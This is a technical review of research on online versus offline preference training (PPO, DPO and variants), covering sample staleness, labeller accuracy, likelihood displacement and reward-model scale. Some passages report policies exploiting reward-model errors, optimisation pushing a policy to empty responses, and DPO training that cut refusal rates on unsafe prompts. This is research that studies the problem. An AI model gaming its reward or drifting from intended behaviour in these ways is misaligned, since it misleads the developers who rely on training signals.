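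In theory, the policy that minimises the IPO loss maximises its win rate against the responses in the dataset, minus a KL penalty. In practice, the trained policies performed far worse than the final online policy, which had written the data. Tang and colleagues suspect that the theory fails because it assumes the dataset could contain any response, whereas the final online policy writes only a narrow range of them.

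They then varied who wrote the two responses in each pair, with the gold model as labeller throughout.

| Source of the two responses | Near the starting policy? | Result of offline training |
|---|---|---|
| The original pairs | Both | Among the best |
| Starting policy, and online policy after 800 steps | One | Among the best |
| Online policy after 800 steps, and after 4,000 | Neither | Weak |
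| Online policy after 4,000 steps, both times | Neither | Weak |

The original pairs count as close to the starting policy because Tang and colleagues had fine-tuned that policy on both responses in each pair. Offline training worked best when at least one response resembled what the starting policy would write. A larger difference in quality between the two responses did not help by itself.

A simplified example shows why training on distant pairs changes the policy so little. Suppose the starting policy produces each kind of response in a pair only once in a million samples. At $\beta = 0.1$, the IPO loss falls to zero if the chosen kind becomes 148 times more likely and the other stays unchanged. The policy would still produce the chosen kind only about once in 7,000 samples, so its typical output would hardly change.

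The offline arm's ordinary data was already close to the starting policy, so the main comparison may understate the gap for a developer whose preference pairs come from other models.

### Judging well and writing well

The online arm may also benefit from a more accurate judge. The proxy agreed with the gold model on roughly 70% to 90% of its training pairs. An offline policy can also judge responses through its implicit rewards, but the offline policies peaked at about 70%. The proxy was also the most accurate judge of responses from the online run, although its accuracy fell as the policy drifted from the original pairs.

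Among the offline runs, however, accuracy at ranking the preference pairs had little correlation with win rate. The online policies produced the best responses but ranked fewer than half of the stored pairs correctly. Tang and colleagues explain that an online policy never masters a fixed set of pairs because its training data changes with every update.

No policy did significantly better than chance at ranking pairs of its own responses. If the gold model follows the Bradley-Terry formula, a policy at the theoretical optimum would rank every pair correctly. The trained policies were probably far from that optimum, which is a reason not to rely on proofs that assume exact optimization.

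These results concern a policy's accuracy as a judge. They don't show whether a more accurate labeller would make fresh samples more useful. The proxy also had an advantage over a standard reward model because it took both responses as input together.

### Larger policies

Tang and colleagues repeated the comparison with policies of 3 billion and 11 billion parameters, keeping the 770-million-parameter proxy. For each size and method, they took the 90th-percentile win rate across all runs and divided it by the online figure.

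On two of the three reported tasks, larger policies learned much more from the shuffled online data, and most of that data's disadvantage relative to online training disappeared. The gap between ordinary offline training and online training also shrank as policies grew, but more slowly. The pattern on the third task, Chatbot Arena, was unclear. Variety in the data may therefore explain more of the online advantage in large policies than in small ones, though an offline developer could get such data only by running the online method first.

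The larger policies also had smaller batches and fewer training steps, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of size. Even the largest is small by current standards, and Tang and colleagues caution that newer models might behave differently.

### When good responses are rare

Tajwar and colleagues studied when fresh samples help by comparing tasks in which the starting policy often produces high-reward responses with tasks in which it rarely does.

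The batch size controlled how stale the responses were. In each round, the policy writes $B$ responses, and the training code splits them into groups of $M$ and makes one update on each group, for $B/M$ updates per round. In the PPO experiments, $M$ was 64. With $B = 64$, every update used fresh responses. With $B = 256$, the fourth update in each round used responses from a policy three updates old. Because $M$ was fixed, the updates were equally noisy in every run.

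The simplest test, by Tajwar and colleagues, was a bandit problem, in which each response earns a reward and has no later consequences. Each response was ten tokens from a vocabulary of 100, and its reward was the average of its tokens' rewards. Training used the true reward, so there was no reward-model error. The policy learned to imitate the best of several samples. For the same total number of samples, it learned faster and reached higher rewards with smaller, fresher batches. Stale samples did much more harm when the highest rewards lay among tokens that the starting policy seldom chose.

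The next three tasks used language models and a reward model fitted to preference pairs. The true reward depended only on length, so the researchers could check whether the policy was really improving.

| Task | True reward | Preference pairs | Effect of fresher samples on PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Min Length | Higher for shorter responses | Similar to the starting policy's responses | Shorter responses, reached sooner |
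| Mode Length | Higher for responses near the dataset's average length | Similar to the starting policy's responses | Little or none |
| Skew Length | Higher for shorter responses | Mostly cut to very short lengths; 5% left as the starting policy wrote them | Shorter responses, with the largest gaps in the reward model's score |

REINFORCE gave broadly similar results, as did reward-weighted regression, which trains the policy to imitate its own samples, with more weight on those with higher rewards. On Mode Length, the runs with the freshest samples were sometimes less stable.

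If the starting policy produces a high-reward response once in 10,000 attempts, a batch of 256 has about a 2.5% chance of including one, so the policy has to improve in stages. Each update makes somewhat better responses more common, which gives the next update more of them to learn from. Samples from an older policy slow this process because they contain fewer of the better responses. If the starting policy already produces a high-reward response once in five attempts, the same batch contains about 50. The policy then needs little improvement, and old samples are much like new ones.

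Ordinary preference training probably resembles the harder tasks. Tajwar and colleagues note that preference labels usually favour much longer responses than the starting policy tends to write. Fresh samples helped PPO move further toward an unusual length because the reward favoured that length. They could increase inherited bias in the same way, by helping a policy move further toward a length that a biased scorer overrates.

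The researchers also trained a 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model on general instructions in a more realistic setting, the simulated preference benchmark AlpacaFarm. Fresher samples gave a higher gold reward with both REINFORCE and reward-weighted regression. This fits the small loss that Ivison and colleagues saw when PPO generated its responses in larger batches.

Reusing samples did less damage than collecting them in large batches. PPO did about as well with eight updates on each batch as with one. Tajwar and colleagues attribute this to PPO's mechanism for limiting updates on responses that no longer match the policy. That can't be the whole explanation, because PPO used the same mechanism in the large-batch runs, where stale samples did hurt. A policy trained to imitate the best of several samples did better with two updates per batch than with one, for the same number of samples, but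 heavy reuse slowed its search for better responses.

Tajwar and colleagues also ran DPO on fresh pairs ranked by the reward model. On Min Length and Skew Length, this online DPO learned faster and reached a better result than PPO and offline DPO. On Mode Length, all the methods performed about equally. Tajwar and colleagues don't claim that online DPO will always beat PPO, but Singhal and colleagues found the same order on their artificial tasks.

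### How stale the samples can be

Generating responses takes most of the time in online training, so developers would like to keep generating while the policy trains. Each update then always uses responses from an earlier version of the policy. Noukhovitch, Huang and colleagues (2024) studied how much of this lag different methods can tolerate in *Asynchronous RLHF*.

Online DPO was the most robust of the methods they tested, and larger policies were more robust than small ones. They trained Llama 3.1 8B to follow instructions 40% faster than by the usual method of alternating between generating and training, and reached the same final performance. Further changes to save computation reduced performance. The finding about online DPO agrees with the mathematics results of Lanchantin and colleagues.

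Most later studies of stale samples concern reasoning tasks and use relatives of PPO. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) compares two set-ups. One generates a large batch and makes several updates on it, much as Tajwar and colleagues did. The other sends new weights to the generator after every update, even in the middle of a response. The two reached similar final performance, but the second needed less computation and worked best when samples could lag by up to eight updates.

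*LlamaRL* (2025) describes the harm from stale samples as negligible once the training method corrects for them. *LLMs Can Learn to Reason Via Off-Policy RL* (2026) reports that a method designed for stale samples matched or beat GRPO on competition mathematics and programming.

These corrections have limits. A common one multiplies each response's contribution by an importance weight, the response's probability under the current policy divided by its probability under the policy that wrote it. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Stable Asynchrony*, found that with very old samples a few responses receive enormous weights and dominate the update. They track the problem with the effective sample size, for which the standard formula is

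$$\frac{\big(\sum_i w_i\big)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}$$

where $w_i$ is the weight of response $i$. If 99 responses have a weight of 1 and one has a weight of 100, the effective sample size is only about 4. Huang and colleagues lower the learning rate when this number drops, and report stable training on samples up to 128 steps old.

The number of updates by itself is a poor measure of staleness. Three updates were enough to slow PPO on the length tasks, while 100 did no visible harm to online DPO in mathematics. The size of the updates, the loss and how far the policy has to move may all contribute. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) notes that developers of asynchronous systems presume nearly on-policy data will keep training stable.

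### Fresh samples or a better labeller?

Online training usually adds a separate model to label the new responses, so the benefit may come partly from that model. Zhang, Zhou and Cai tried to separate the labeling model's effect from the effect of training on new responses.

The experiment used a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia policy trained on 4,700 single-turn prompts from HH-RLHF. Offline DPO used the stored preference pairs. Iterative DPO, a semi-online method, ran for three rounds, each with a third of the prompts. In each round, the current policy wrote eight responses per prompt, and a labeller selected the best and worst as a new pair. In the standard version, the labeller was an ordinary reward model fitted to the stored pairs, with the same size and starting checkpoint as the policy. In another version, the labeller used the implicit rewards of a DPO-style policy.

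Zhang, Zhou and Cai also propose DP3O, which fits the same reward model but needs no new responses. DP3O uses the reward model's estimated probability $\hat p$ that the chosen response is better. Where DPO treats every label as certain, DP3O trains the policy toward the probability

$$\alpha + (1-\alpha)\,\hat p$$

With $\alpha = 1$ this is ordinary DPO, and with $\alpha = 0$ the policy learns only from the reward model's estimates. A near-tie then has less influence than a clear win, so DP3O recovers some of what DPO's labels leave out about the size of the difference.

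A gold reward model scored the results. Each win rate below is the average of two win rates, one against the starting policy's responses and the other against the chosen responses in the dataset.

| Source of the preference signal | Stored responses | Fresh responses |
|---|---|---|
| Dataset labels | 63.3% | not applicable |
| Implicit rewards, used as labels | not given | 66.8% |
| Fitted reward model, used as labels | not given | 72.7% |
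| Fitted reward model, used as probabilities | 68.0% | 74.3% |

The gap between offline and iterative DPO was 9.4 points. Training on fresh responses labelled by implicit rewards accounts for 3.5 of those points, and labelling them with the reward model instead accounts for the other 5.9. DP3O closed half of the gap without generating any responses. Its result was almost five points below iterative DPO's, though Zhang, Zhou and Cai describe the two as comparable.

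Fresh samples can add more than 3.5 points. When the reward model supplied probabilities, moving from stored to fresh responses added 6.3 points. A good labeller seems to make fresh samples more valuable, so neither the labeller nor the fresh samples account for a fixed share of the gap.

Part of the 3.5 points may also come from selection, since the best and worst of eight responses usually differ more than two stored ones. Each method made only about 73 updates, with 4,700 prompts in batches of 64, and the paper does not report how much results varied between runs. The paper is also inconsistent about whether the gold model relabelled the stored pairs, as the main text says, or served only as a judge, as an appendix says.

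Zhang, Zhou and Cai argue that a reward model learns more than a policy from the same pairs because the policy, which assigns a probability to every token, can represent more preference patterns, including meaningless ones. They trained a DPO policy and a reward model on HH-RLHF pairs with randomly assigned labels. After three passes, the policy had memorised the labels almost perfectly, while the reward model still predicted them no better than chance. This fits Swamy and colleagues' view that judging is simpler to learn than writing, but three passes may have been too few for the reward model to memorise the labels.

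### When the labeller is wrong

If fresh samples help more when the labeller is good, a bad labeller could make them harmful. Zhang, Zhou and Cai repeated the experiment with some of the preference labels flipped at random.

| Labels flipped | Offline DPO | Iterative DPO, round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | DP3O |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.3% | 41.2% | 61.8% | 72.7% | 68.0% |
| 30% | 49.1% | 40.9% | 44.2% | 54.4% | 59.6% |
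| 45% | 37.6% | 19.3% | 12.8% | 11.3% | 39.9% |

With 30% of the labels flipped, iterative DPO still beat offline DPO, but by less. With 45% flipped, iterative DPO got worse in every round, and its final policy won only 16.8% of comparisons against the starting policy. The offline DPO policy won 52.1%, so offline training had barely changed the policy's quality.

A reward model fitted to randomly flipped labels makes systematic errors, even though the flips themselves have no systematic bias, such as a preference for long answers. Training can then push the policy toward responses that these errors overrate. The result suggests that training on fresh samples can make a policy reflect a scorer's errors more than offline training does.

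A labeller that starts out accurate can become unreliable as the policy changes, as the proxy did for Tang and colleagues. *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026) raises the same concern about using a 0.5-billion-parameter model to label responses from a 3-billion-parameter one. Those responses differed noticeably from the chosen responses in the offline data, and the paper warns that online training may give poorer results unless the developer keeps updating the labeller.

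## What does lowering the probability of rejected responses contribute?

Besides the samples and the labeller, the results may depend on the negative gradient, the part of an update that lowers the probability of particular responses. In most tests, it makes offline training more effective. PPO also has a negative gradient, but applies it to different responses with different weights.

### The two gradients

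DPO's update on a pair gives the gradients of the two log-probabilities the same weight, $\beta\,\sigma\big(\hat r(x,y_l)-\hat r(x,y_w)\big)$, with a plus sign for the chosen response and a minus sign for the rejected one. On one sampled response, before the clip takes effect, PPO moves the parameters in the direction

$$\sum_t \hat A_t\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)$$

If every token has the same advantage, as in REINFORCE, this becomes $(r(x,y)-b)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$. Here $b$ is the baseline, an estimate of the policy's usual reward on the prompt. A response that scores below $b$ gets a negative weight and becomes less likely.

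Suppose a prompt has two responses and PPO's baseline is their average reward. PPO weights the responses +2.5 and −2.5 if their rewards differ by 5, but only +0.005 and −0.005 if they differ by 0.01. DPO with $\beta=0.1$ starts at +0.05 and −0.05 in both cases. Its weights shrink to about 0.005 once the policy's implicit reward for the preferred response exceeds that for the rejected one by 3, regardless of the reward model's scores. DPO also has to push one response up and the other down, while PPO with a different baseline can lower both if both score below it. DPO has no counterpart to PPO's clip, which restrains each update.

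For fresh samples, subtracting a constant baseline from every reward makes the update less noisy but does not change its average, because $\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ averages to zero over the policy's own responses. If all the rewards were positive and there were no baseline, PPO would try to raise the probability of every sampled response, but it would push hardest on the best ones, and the others would lose probability on average. This argument fails for stored responses once the policy has moved away from the distribution they came from. In offline training, the negative gradient can therefore change the direction of learning as well as the noise.

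### Offline training with and without it

Tajwar and colleagues compared offline losses that lower the probability of rejected responses with losses that only raise the probability of better ones. They plotted most of the results as curves, without a table of values.

In the bandit problem, the starting policy put most of its probability near token 15 out of 100. The reward peaked at token 70 in one version and token 20 in the other. IPO, which has a negative gradient that lowers the probability of rejected responses, earned more reward than two methods without one, imitating the best of ten samples and reward-weighted regression. Adding a term to the imitation loss that lowered the probability of the other nine samples closed most of its gap to IPO. The researchers had to switch this term off for responses that were already unlikely, because the loss could otherwise fall without limit. The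 policies trained with a negative gradient also moved further from the reference policy.

The benefit was smaller when the reward peaked at token 20, close to the tokens the starting policy usually produced. With the same peak, imitation beat IPO in a simpler version with one-token responses.

The length tasks showed a similar pattern. When the goal was short responses (Min Length and Skew Length), DPO produced much shorter ones than fine-tuning on the chosen responses alone. When the goal was to match the dataset's average length (Mode Length), the methods performed about equally. On real preference data, DPO raised the gold reward more than fine-tuning on chosen responses did, for both Pythia 1.4B on AlpacaFarm and Mistral 7B on UltraFeedback.

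Fine-tuning on the chosen responses also made the rejected ones more likely, probably because the two are similar, and the difference between their log-probabilities hardly grew. A negative gradient widens that difference directly by lowering the probability of the rejected responses.

### Adding it to on-policy sampling

Tajwar and colleagues then tested whether fresh samples and the negative gradient each add a benefit. The table shows the reward in the harder bandit problem and the final response length in two tasks where shorter is better. The figures after ± are the paper's measure of spread.

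| Method | Fresh samples | Negative gradient | Bandit reward | Min Length | Skew Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offline DPO or IPO | No | Yes | 0.82 ± 0.04 | 1.0 ± 0.0 | 11.8 ± 14.0 |
| Reward-weighted regression | Yes | No | 0.88 ± 0.01 | 65.5 ± 36.7 | 15.8 ± 9.3 |
| PPO | Yes | Yes | 0.92 ± 0.01 | 20.5 ± 25.4 | 15.8 ± 11.1 |
| Online DPO or IPO | Yes | Yes | 0.92 ± 0.01 | 1.0 ± 0.0 | 0.0 ± 0.0 |

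On Min Length, online DPO only tied with offline DPO, but took 0.4 hours instead of 1.3. PPO took 4.8 hours and ended with longer responses, but its results varied so much that it is uncertain how much worse it did. A length of zero on Skew Length means an empty response, which is the right answer to this artificial task and shows how far optimizing a simple reward can push a policy.

PPO and online DPO both use fresh samples and a negative gradient, yet their results differ on the length tasks. Tajwar and colleagues suggest that the DPO loss gives a stronger and less noisy signal from the same samples. PPO also uses a value function and clipping, and this test varied neither.

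### Mode-seeking and mode-covering objectives

Tajwar and colleagues use the two directions of KL divergence to explain why both features help. Let $p$ be the current policy and $q$ the ideal one. Maximising the RLHF objective minimises the reverse KL divergence, $\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)$, while offline imitation minimises the forward KL divergence, $\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p)$, with respect to a reweighted version of the data.

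Reverse KL is called mode-seeking because it tends to concentrate probability on some of the good responses. Forward KL is called mode-covering because it tends to spread probability over all of them. If each response has its own logit, one gradient step with learning rate $\eta$ changes the logits by

$$\text{forward: } \eta\,(q-p), \qquad \text{reverse: } \eta\,p\,\Big[\log\frac{q}{p}+\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)\Big]$$

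Suppose responses A and B are equally good, but the policy currently prefers a poor response, C. One step with $\eta=1$ has these effects:

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current policy | 25% | 5% | 70% |
| Ideal policy | 45% | 45% | 10% |
| After a forward-KL step | 40% | 10% | 50% |
| After a reverse-KL step | 46% | 7% | 47% |

Reverse KL moves more probability away from C than forward KL does, and most of it goes to A, which was already the more likely of the two good responses. Forward KL raises B's probability more. Both would eventually reach the ideal policy, so the difference matters only because real training stops early.

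DPO does not minimise reverse KL on a fixed dataset, so Tajwar and colleagues give a separate argument for DPO. They prove that for any policy there is some set of preference pairs on which a negative gradient widens the difference between chosen and rejected responses at least as fast as training without one. This guarantee is weak because a real dataset may not contain those pairs.

The theory also fits one of their results poorly. The negative gradient helped most when the best responses were rare, but the factor $p$ in the reverse-KL update means that a rare response gains little probability at first. The two may be compatible if the policy improves gradually, moving through more common, somewhat better responses before it reaches the best ones.

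### Imitating only the better response

Tang and colleagues repeated their comparison of online and offline training with the best-of-2 loss, which minimises $-\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)$ on the better response in each pair, as in ordinary fine-tuning. This removes the negative gradient, the part of the update that lowers the probability of rejected responses.

Online training still gave better results at a given KL divergence on most tasks. The exception was Chatbot Arena, where offline training did about as well, and slightly better at high KL divergence. So the negative gradient isn't the main reason offline training falls behind in these experiments.

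The reason offline training falls behind seems to depend on whether the loss lowers the probability of rejected responses. Under the best-of-2 loss, shuffled data from the online run gave about the same results as online training, over the KL divergences the runs reached, so the range of responses in the data could account for most of the gap. Under the IPO loss, shuffling left a clear gap on most tasks. One possible reason is that imitating an old response is usually harmless if the response is good, while lowering the probability of a response the policy no longer produces teaches it little and can disturb its other probabilities.

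### Why the chosen response can become less likely

Tang and colleagues also tracked the probability of the chosen responses in the original pairs. It fell in the online, offline and shuffled-data runs, and fell most in the offline ones. The offline policies still improved. They learned to rank the pairs by making the chosen responses unlikely and the rejected ones even less likely.

Some fall is unavoidable under certain conditions. *Reinforcement Learning for Scalable and Trustworthy Intelligent Systems* (2026) reviews an argument that DPO must always lower the chosen response's likelihood. For responses drawn from the reference policy,

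$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)-\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\big]=-\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,\pi_\theta)\le 0$$

If the chosen responses follow the reference policy's distribution, any change to the policy lowers their average log-probability. Tajwar and colleagues object that in typical data, the chosen and rejected responses taken together follow that distribution. The average over both must then fall under either PPO or DPO, but the average for the chosen responses alone can rise. It rose when Mistral 7B was trained on UltraFeedback, whereas the averages for chosen and rejected responses both fell when Pythia 1.4B was trained on AlpacaFarm.

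Whether the chosen response gains depends largely on how similar it is to the rejected one. Let $g_w$ and $g_l$ be the gradients of their log-probabilities. A small DPO step changes

- the chosen response's log-probability in proportion to $\|g_w\|^2-g_w\cdot g_l$
- the rejected response's log-probability in proportion to $g_w\cdot g_l-\|g_l\|^2$
- the difference between them in proportion to $\|g_w-g_l\|^2$

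The difference between the log-probabilities of the chosen and rejected responses can only grow, but both responses can still become less likely. For example, if $\|g_w\|=1$, $\|g_l\|=2$ and $g_w\cdot g_l=1.2$, the changes are −0.2 for the chosen response and −2.8 for the rejected one.

Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, call this fall in the chosen response's likelihood likelihood displacement. They derived a similarity score, CHES, from the network's hidden embeddings, the internal vectors from which it predicts each token. If $H_w$ and $H_l$ are the sums of these vectors over the two responses, the score is

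$$H_w\cdot H_l-\|H_w\|^2$$

This has the same form as the condition above under which the chosen response loses probability. An experiment to test it ranked UltraFeedback pairs by CHES and trained on groups of 512 pairs from five points in the ranking. The probability of chosen responses fell further with each higher-scoring group, and it rose in the low-scoring groups. Edit distance, the number of changes needed to turn one text into the other, did not predict the falls.

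In high-scoring pairs, the rejected response was often longer than the chosen one. The same loss may therefore treat a preference for short answers differently from a preference for long ones, even if the labels are equally consistent.

### Where the lost probability goes

Lowering the probability of both responses in a pair raises the probability of other responses. In the three-response counterexample of Xu and colleagues, the probability could move to a response that no pair contained. Razin and colleagues found that it can move to a response that means the opposite of the preferred one.

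In one experiment, each DPO run trained a model on a single prompt with one-word responses, and the results were averaged over ten prompts. When OLMo-1B was trained to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to 0.01 at its lowest point, while "Yes" became more likely. When Llama 3 8B was trained to prefer "Sure" to "Yes", the probability of "Sure" fell from 0.98 to 0.39, and the responses that became more likely included "No" and "Never".

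As a simplified example, suppose the network places the three words on one line, with "Never" at −2, "No" at −1 and "Yes" at +1. Training the policy to prefer "No" to "Never" moves the network's state by the difference between their positions, which is +1. The logits then change by −2, −1 and +1. If the starting probabilities were 5% for "Never", 90% for "No" and 5% for "Yes", they become about 1%, 70% and 29%. The probability of "No" relative to "Never" has increased, but "Yes" is now almost six times as likely as before.

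*Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning* (Ren and Sutherland, 2024) describes another mechanism, the squeezing effect. When a gradient step lowers one token's log-probability, the other tokens' logits rise in proportion to their own current probabilities. Suppose four tokens have probabilities of 60%, 30%, 9% and 1%, and one large step ($\eta=1$) lowers the last one. The new probabilities are about 68%, 25%, 6% and 0.2%. The rejected token lost less than one percentage point, but the most likely token gained about eight, mostly from the other two.

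Ren (2025) notes in an online summary of the work that squeezing is stronger when the rejected token is already unlikely. If the step had lowered the 30% token's probability instead, the 9% token would have fallen only to about 7%.

When both responses in a DPO pair are one token long, the upward push on the chosen token cancels this effect on the other logits. In longer responses, the upward and downward pushes stop cancelling once the texts diverge, because each then applies to a different context. Shared parameters can spread the squeezing to other responses, including the chosen one. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) also links the squeezing to a tendency to repeat phrases.

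### Do a model's own responses prevent it?

Pairs sampled from the policy should reduce squeezing, since their rejected responses are ones the policy might write. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025), on models that handle images and text, attributes squeezing to "easy negatives", rejected responses that already have low probability under the model. It finds that DPO's weight on these responses often doesn't shrink enough to make their gradients harmless. The weight depends on how far the policy has moved from the reference policy, so even a rejected response that was very unlikely from the start begins with full weight.

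But a model's own responses also tend to resemble each other, which makes displacement worse. Razin and colleagues sampled two responses per unsafe prompt from a model that already refused most such requests. They preferred refusals to other responses and used a reward model to break ties. For over 70% of the prompts, both responses were refusals. DPO training on these pairs was meant to make the models refuse more often, and it did the opposite:

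| Model | Refusals before DPO | Refusals after DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B IT | 80.5% | 54.8% |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 74.4% | 33.4% |

These rates are for the training prompts, and rates on held-out prompts fell by similar amounts. Training on only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-normalised CHES scores prevented the fall and raised refusal rates. Adding a fine-tuning term on the chosen responses also prevented the fall, but raised refusal rates less. Pairs written by a range of other models and labelled by people caused no displacement, even though they were further from the policy being trained.

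On-policy pairs are therefore no safeguard if the policy samples them only once, before training. Sampling new responses throughout training might work better. If the policy started to comply with unsafe requests, some of its new responses would be harmful, and an accurate scorer would give them low scores, a correction that offline DPO never gets. The online runs of Tang and colleagues are consistent with this, since the chosen responses lost less probability there than offline, but those runs did not test refusals.

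### Does the negative gradient separate DPO from PPO?

DPO and PPO both have a negative gradient, but they apply it to different responses. PPO mostly lowers the probability of responses the policy has just produced, so once a response becomes rare, it is seldom sampled and lowered again. Offline DPO keeps lowering the probability of the same stored responses, though with less weight as the policy learns to rank them correctly, and it gets no information about the responses that gain probability in their place.

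Online DPO removes most of this difference, but it can still displace probability when its two samples are very similar. PPO may be less prone to this, because similar responses with nearly equal rewards get nearly equal advantages, and its objective doesn't require widening the gap between their probabilities. None of these experiments measured displacement under PPO and online DPO with the same reward model.

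Displacement also complicates the measurement of inherited bias. In the refusal experiment, training shifted a feature of the models' responses in the opposite direction to the labels. An experimenter who only compared response length or refusal rates before and after training could mistake such a side effect for a bias in the scorer. Training with two versions of the scorer that differ only in how they treat the measured feature would help distinguish the side effect from inherited bias.

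## Does a larger reward model change the comparison?

PPO learns everything about preferences from its reward model, so a better one might widen its lead over DPO. Ivison and colleagues tested this by replacing PPO's 13-billion-parameter reward model with a 70-billion-parameter one. The larger model was much better at picking good responses, but the policy trained with it scored only 0.6 points higher. They didn't test DPO with help from the larger model, so this gain doesn't show that PPO benefits from it more than DPO would.

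### Four reward models for one policy

Ivison and colleagues trained reward models of both sizes on two datasets, UltraFeedback and one they call Mix. Mix had about 260,000 pairs and combined UltraFeedback with samples of the same size from StackExchange, HH-RLHF and Nectar, plus two smaller datasets.

Ivison and colleagues evaluated each reward model directly in two ways. The first was *RewardBench* (2024), which checks whether a reward model scores the better of two responses higher, where people have verified which one is better. The second was best-of-16 sampling, in which every reward model chose from the same 16 responses to each prompt, generated by the fine-tuned 13B policy. They then trained the 13B policy with PPO against each reward model, using UltraFeedback prompts.

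| Reward model | RewardBench score | Gain from best-of-16 | GSM8k after PPO | AlpacaEval 2 after PPO | Average after PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13B, UltraFeedback | 61.0 | 5.8 | 53.0 | 26.1 | 62.2 |
| 13B, Mix | 79.8 | 7.3 | 51.0 | 25.7 | 61.6 |
| 70B, UltraFeedback | 73.6 | 10.3 | 58.0 | 26.7 | 62.8 |
| 70B, Mix | 73.9 | 9.5 | 51.5 | 31.6 | 61.8 |

(The paper's results for individual benchmarks imply slightly smaller best-of-16 gains for the 70B models, about 10 and 8.5 points.)

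With UltraFeedback as the training data, the larger reward model nearly doubled the gain from best-of-16, but raised the PPO policy's average only from 62.2 to 62.8. About 0.4 of those 0.6 points came from GSM8k, a set of grade-school mathematics problems. A second PPO run with the 13B reward model scored 61.7, so the gain is about as large as the difference between two runs with the same set-up.

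The two averages cover different benchmarks, but this explains little of the contrast. In the four categories they share, the PPO policy's average gain was only about 0.75 points. The biggest difference was on Big Bench Hard, a collection of reasoning tasks. There, the larger reward model raised the best-of-16 score from 50.0 to 59.9, while the PPO results imply a fall of about one point.

More varied training data did not help PPO's average either. Training the 13B reward model on Mix raised its RewardBench score by almost 19 points, but the resulting policy's average was 0.6 points lower. With the 70B reward model, Mix lowered the policy's average by one point, although its AlpacaEval 2 score rose by 4.9 points. Ivison and colleagues suspect that noisy coding examples from StackExchange harmed the larger reward model.

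*RewardBench 2* (2025) reports a similar plateau on a newer model. Its PPO runs used 17 reward models and all started from the fine-tuned Tülu 3 8B, which averaged 54.1. Poor reward models produced poor policies, but every reward model from decent to good produced a policy about as good as Tülu 3's DPO model, which scored 60.3. The best PPO policy scored higher than that. The DPO model had learned from the same preference data as the reward models, so this comparison also has shared labels and different scorers.

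### New prompts and a newer starting model

PPO can train on prompts that have no preference labels, because the reward model scores whatever the policy generates. When Ivison and colleagues trained on mathematics prompts from the GSM8k training set with a 70B reward model, the policy's GSM8k score rose from 46% to as much as 62%. The 13B UltraFeedback reward model gave worse results with mathematics prompts than with UltraFeedback's own, perhaps because it generalised poorly to unfamiliar prompts.

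The benefit did not extend to general training. When mathematics and coding prompts replaced some of the UltraFeedback prompts, with the total kept at 60,908, the average score fell by 0.3 to 0.7 points with all four reward models.

When Ivison and colleagues repeated the comparison with Llama 3 8B, they also tried a 70B reward model, which raised PPO's average from 64.9 to 65.8. When they switched the 70B run to the mixed prompts, its average dropped to 58.9, 2.4 points below the model's score before preference training. Reasoning fell from 60.8 to 40.6, truthfulness by 10.4 points and coding by 6.8. The paper says only that mixed prompts did not improve performance. The same change had lowered the Llama 2 policy's score by 0.4 points, so the drop may have come more from a failed training run than from the prompts. In the group's pilot experiments, PPO had sometimes collapsed when they trained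 for more than one pass.

### Why better choices need not give a better policy

A reward model tends to become less reliable as training changes the policy. Best-of-16 sampling avoids this problem because all the responses come from the starting policy. A larger reward model can score those responses much more accurately without being much more accurate on the ones the policy produces later in PPO training.

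Longer training shows the effect of this drift. When Ivison and colleagues trained a policy against the 70B UltraFeedback reward model for three passes instead of one, its AlpacaEval 2 score kept improving. Its GSM8k score peaked after one pass, and its score on IFEval, which checks whether responses obey explicit constraints such as a minimum length, peaked after half a pass. The reward model was trained on GPT-4's preferences, and GPT-4 also judges AlpacaEval, so the policy kept improving on the test closest to its reward while getting worse on the other two.

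The KL penalty also differed between the runs. Ivison and colleagues set $\beta$ to 0.05 for the smaller reward models and 0.0325 for the larger ones, because pilot runs showed that only the larger ones benefited from a weaker penalty. As $\beta$ fell, the average score dropped sharply with the 13B UltraFeedback reward model but not with the 70B one. Tuning $\beta$ separately makes sense for a developer choosing a reward model, but it means the 0.6-point gain reflects both the larger model's better scoring and the policy's greater freedom to move away from the reference policy.

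Another possible reason is reward variance, which measures how far apart a reward model's scores are for responses the policy is likely to give:

$$\mathrm{Var}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[r(x,y)\big]=\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_{y,y'\sim\pi_\theta}\Big[\big(r(x,y)-r(x,y')\big)^2\Big]$$

Suppose a policy gives two responses equally often. One reward model scores them 0 and 1, so the reward variance is 0.25. Another scores them 0.45 and 0.55, so the variance is 0.0025. Both models rank the responses in the same order, so they are equally accurate, but the difference in reward that PPO learns from is ten times smaller with the second model.

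*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proves that low reward variance slows training however accurate the reward model is. If $v$ is the average reward variance at the start, the time needed to raise the reward by a fixed amount grows at least as fast as $v^{-1/3}$. A thousandfold drop in variance therefore makes this minimum time ten times longer. The proof covers exact gradient steps on the RLHF objective, without PPO's clip or value function.

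They tested the idea with RLOO on a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia policy, using another reward model as the true reward. They made one of their six proxies by compressing the true reward's scores closer together without changing their order. This proxy was therefore perfectly accurate, but its variance was only 0.11, compared with 0.31 to 0.63 for the others. Training on it raised the true reward more slowly than training on less accurate proxies. For about the first two passes, training on one imperfect proxy raised the true reward more than training on the true reward directly, but with longer training the gains from proxies levelled off sooner and could reverse.

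After one pass, the increase in true reward had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance and −0.51 with accuracy on stored pairs. An average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation, 0.94. These figures come from only six reward models, one of which the researchers built to separate accuracy from variance, so they aren't evidence that accuracy is generally harmful.

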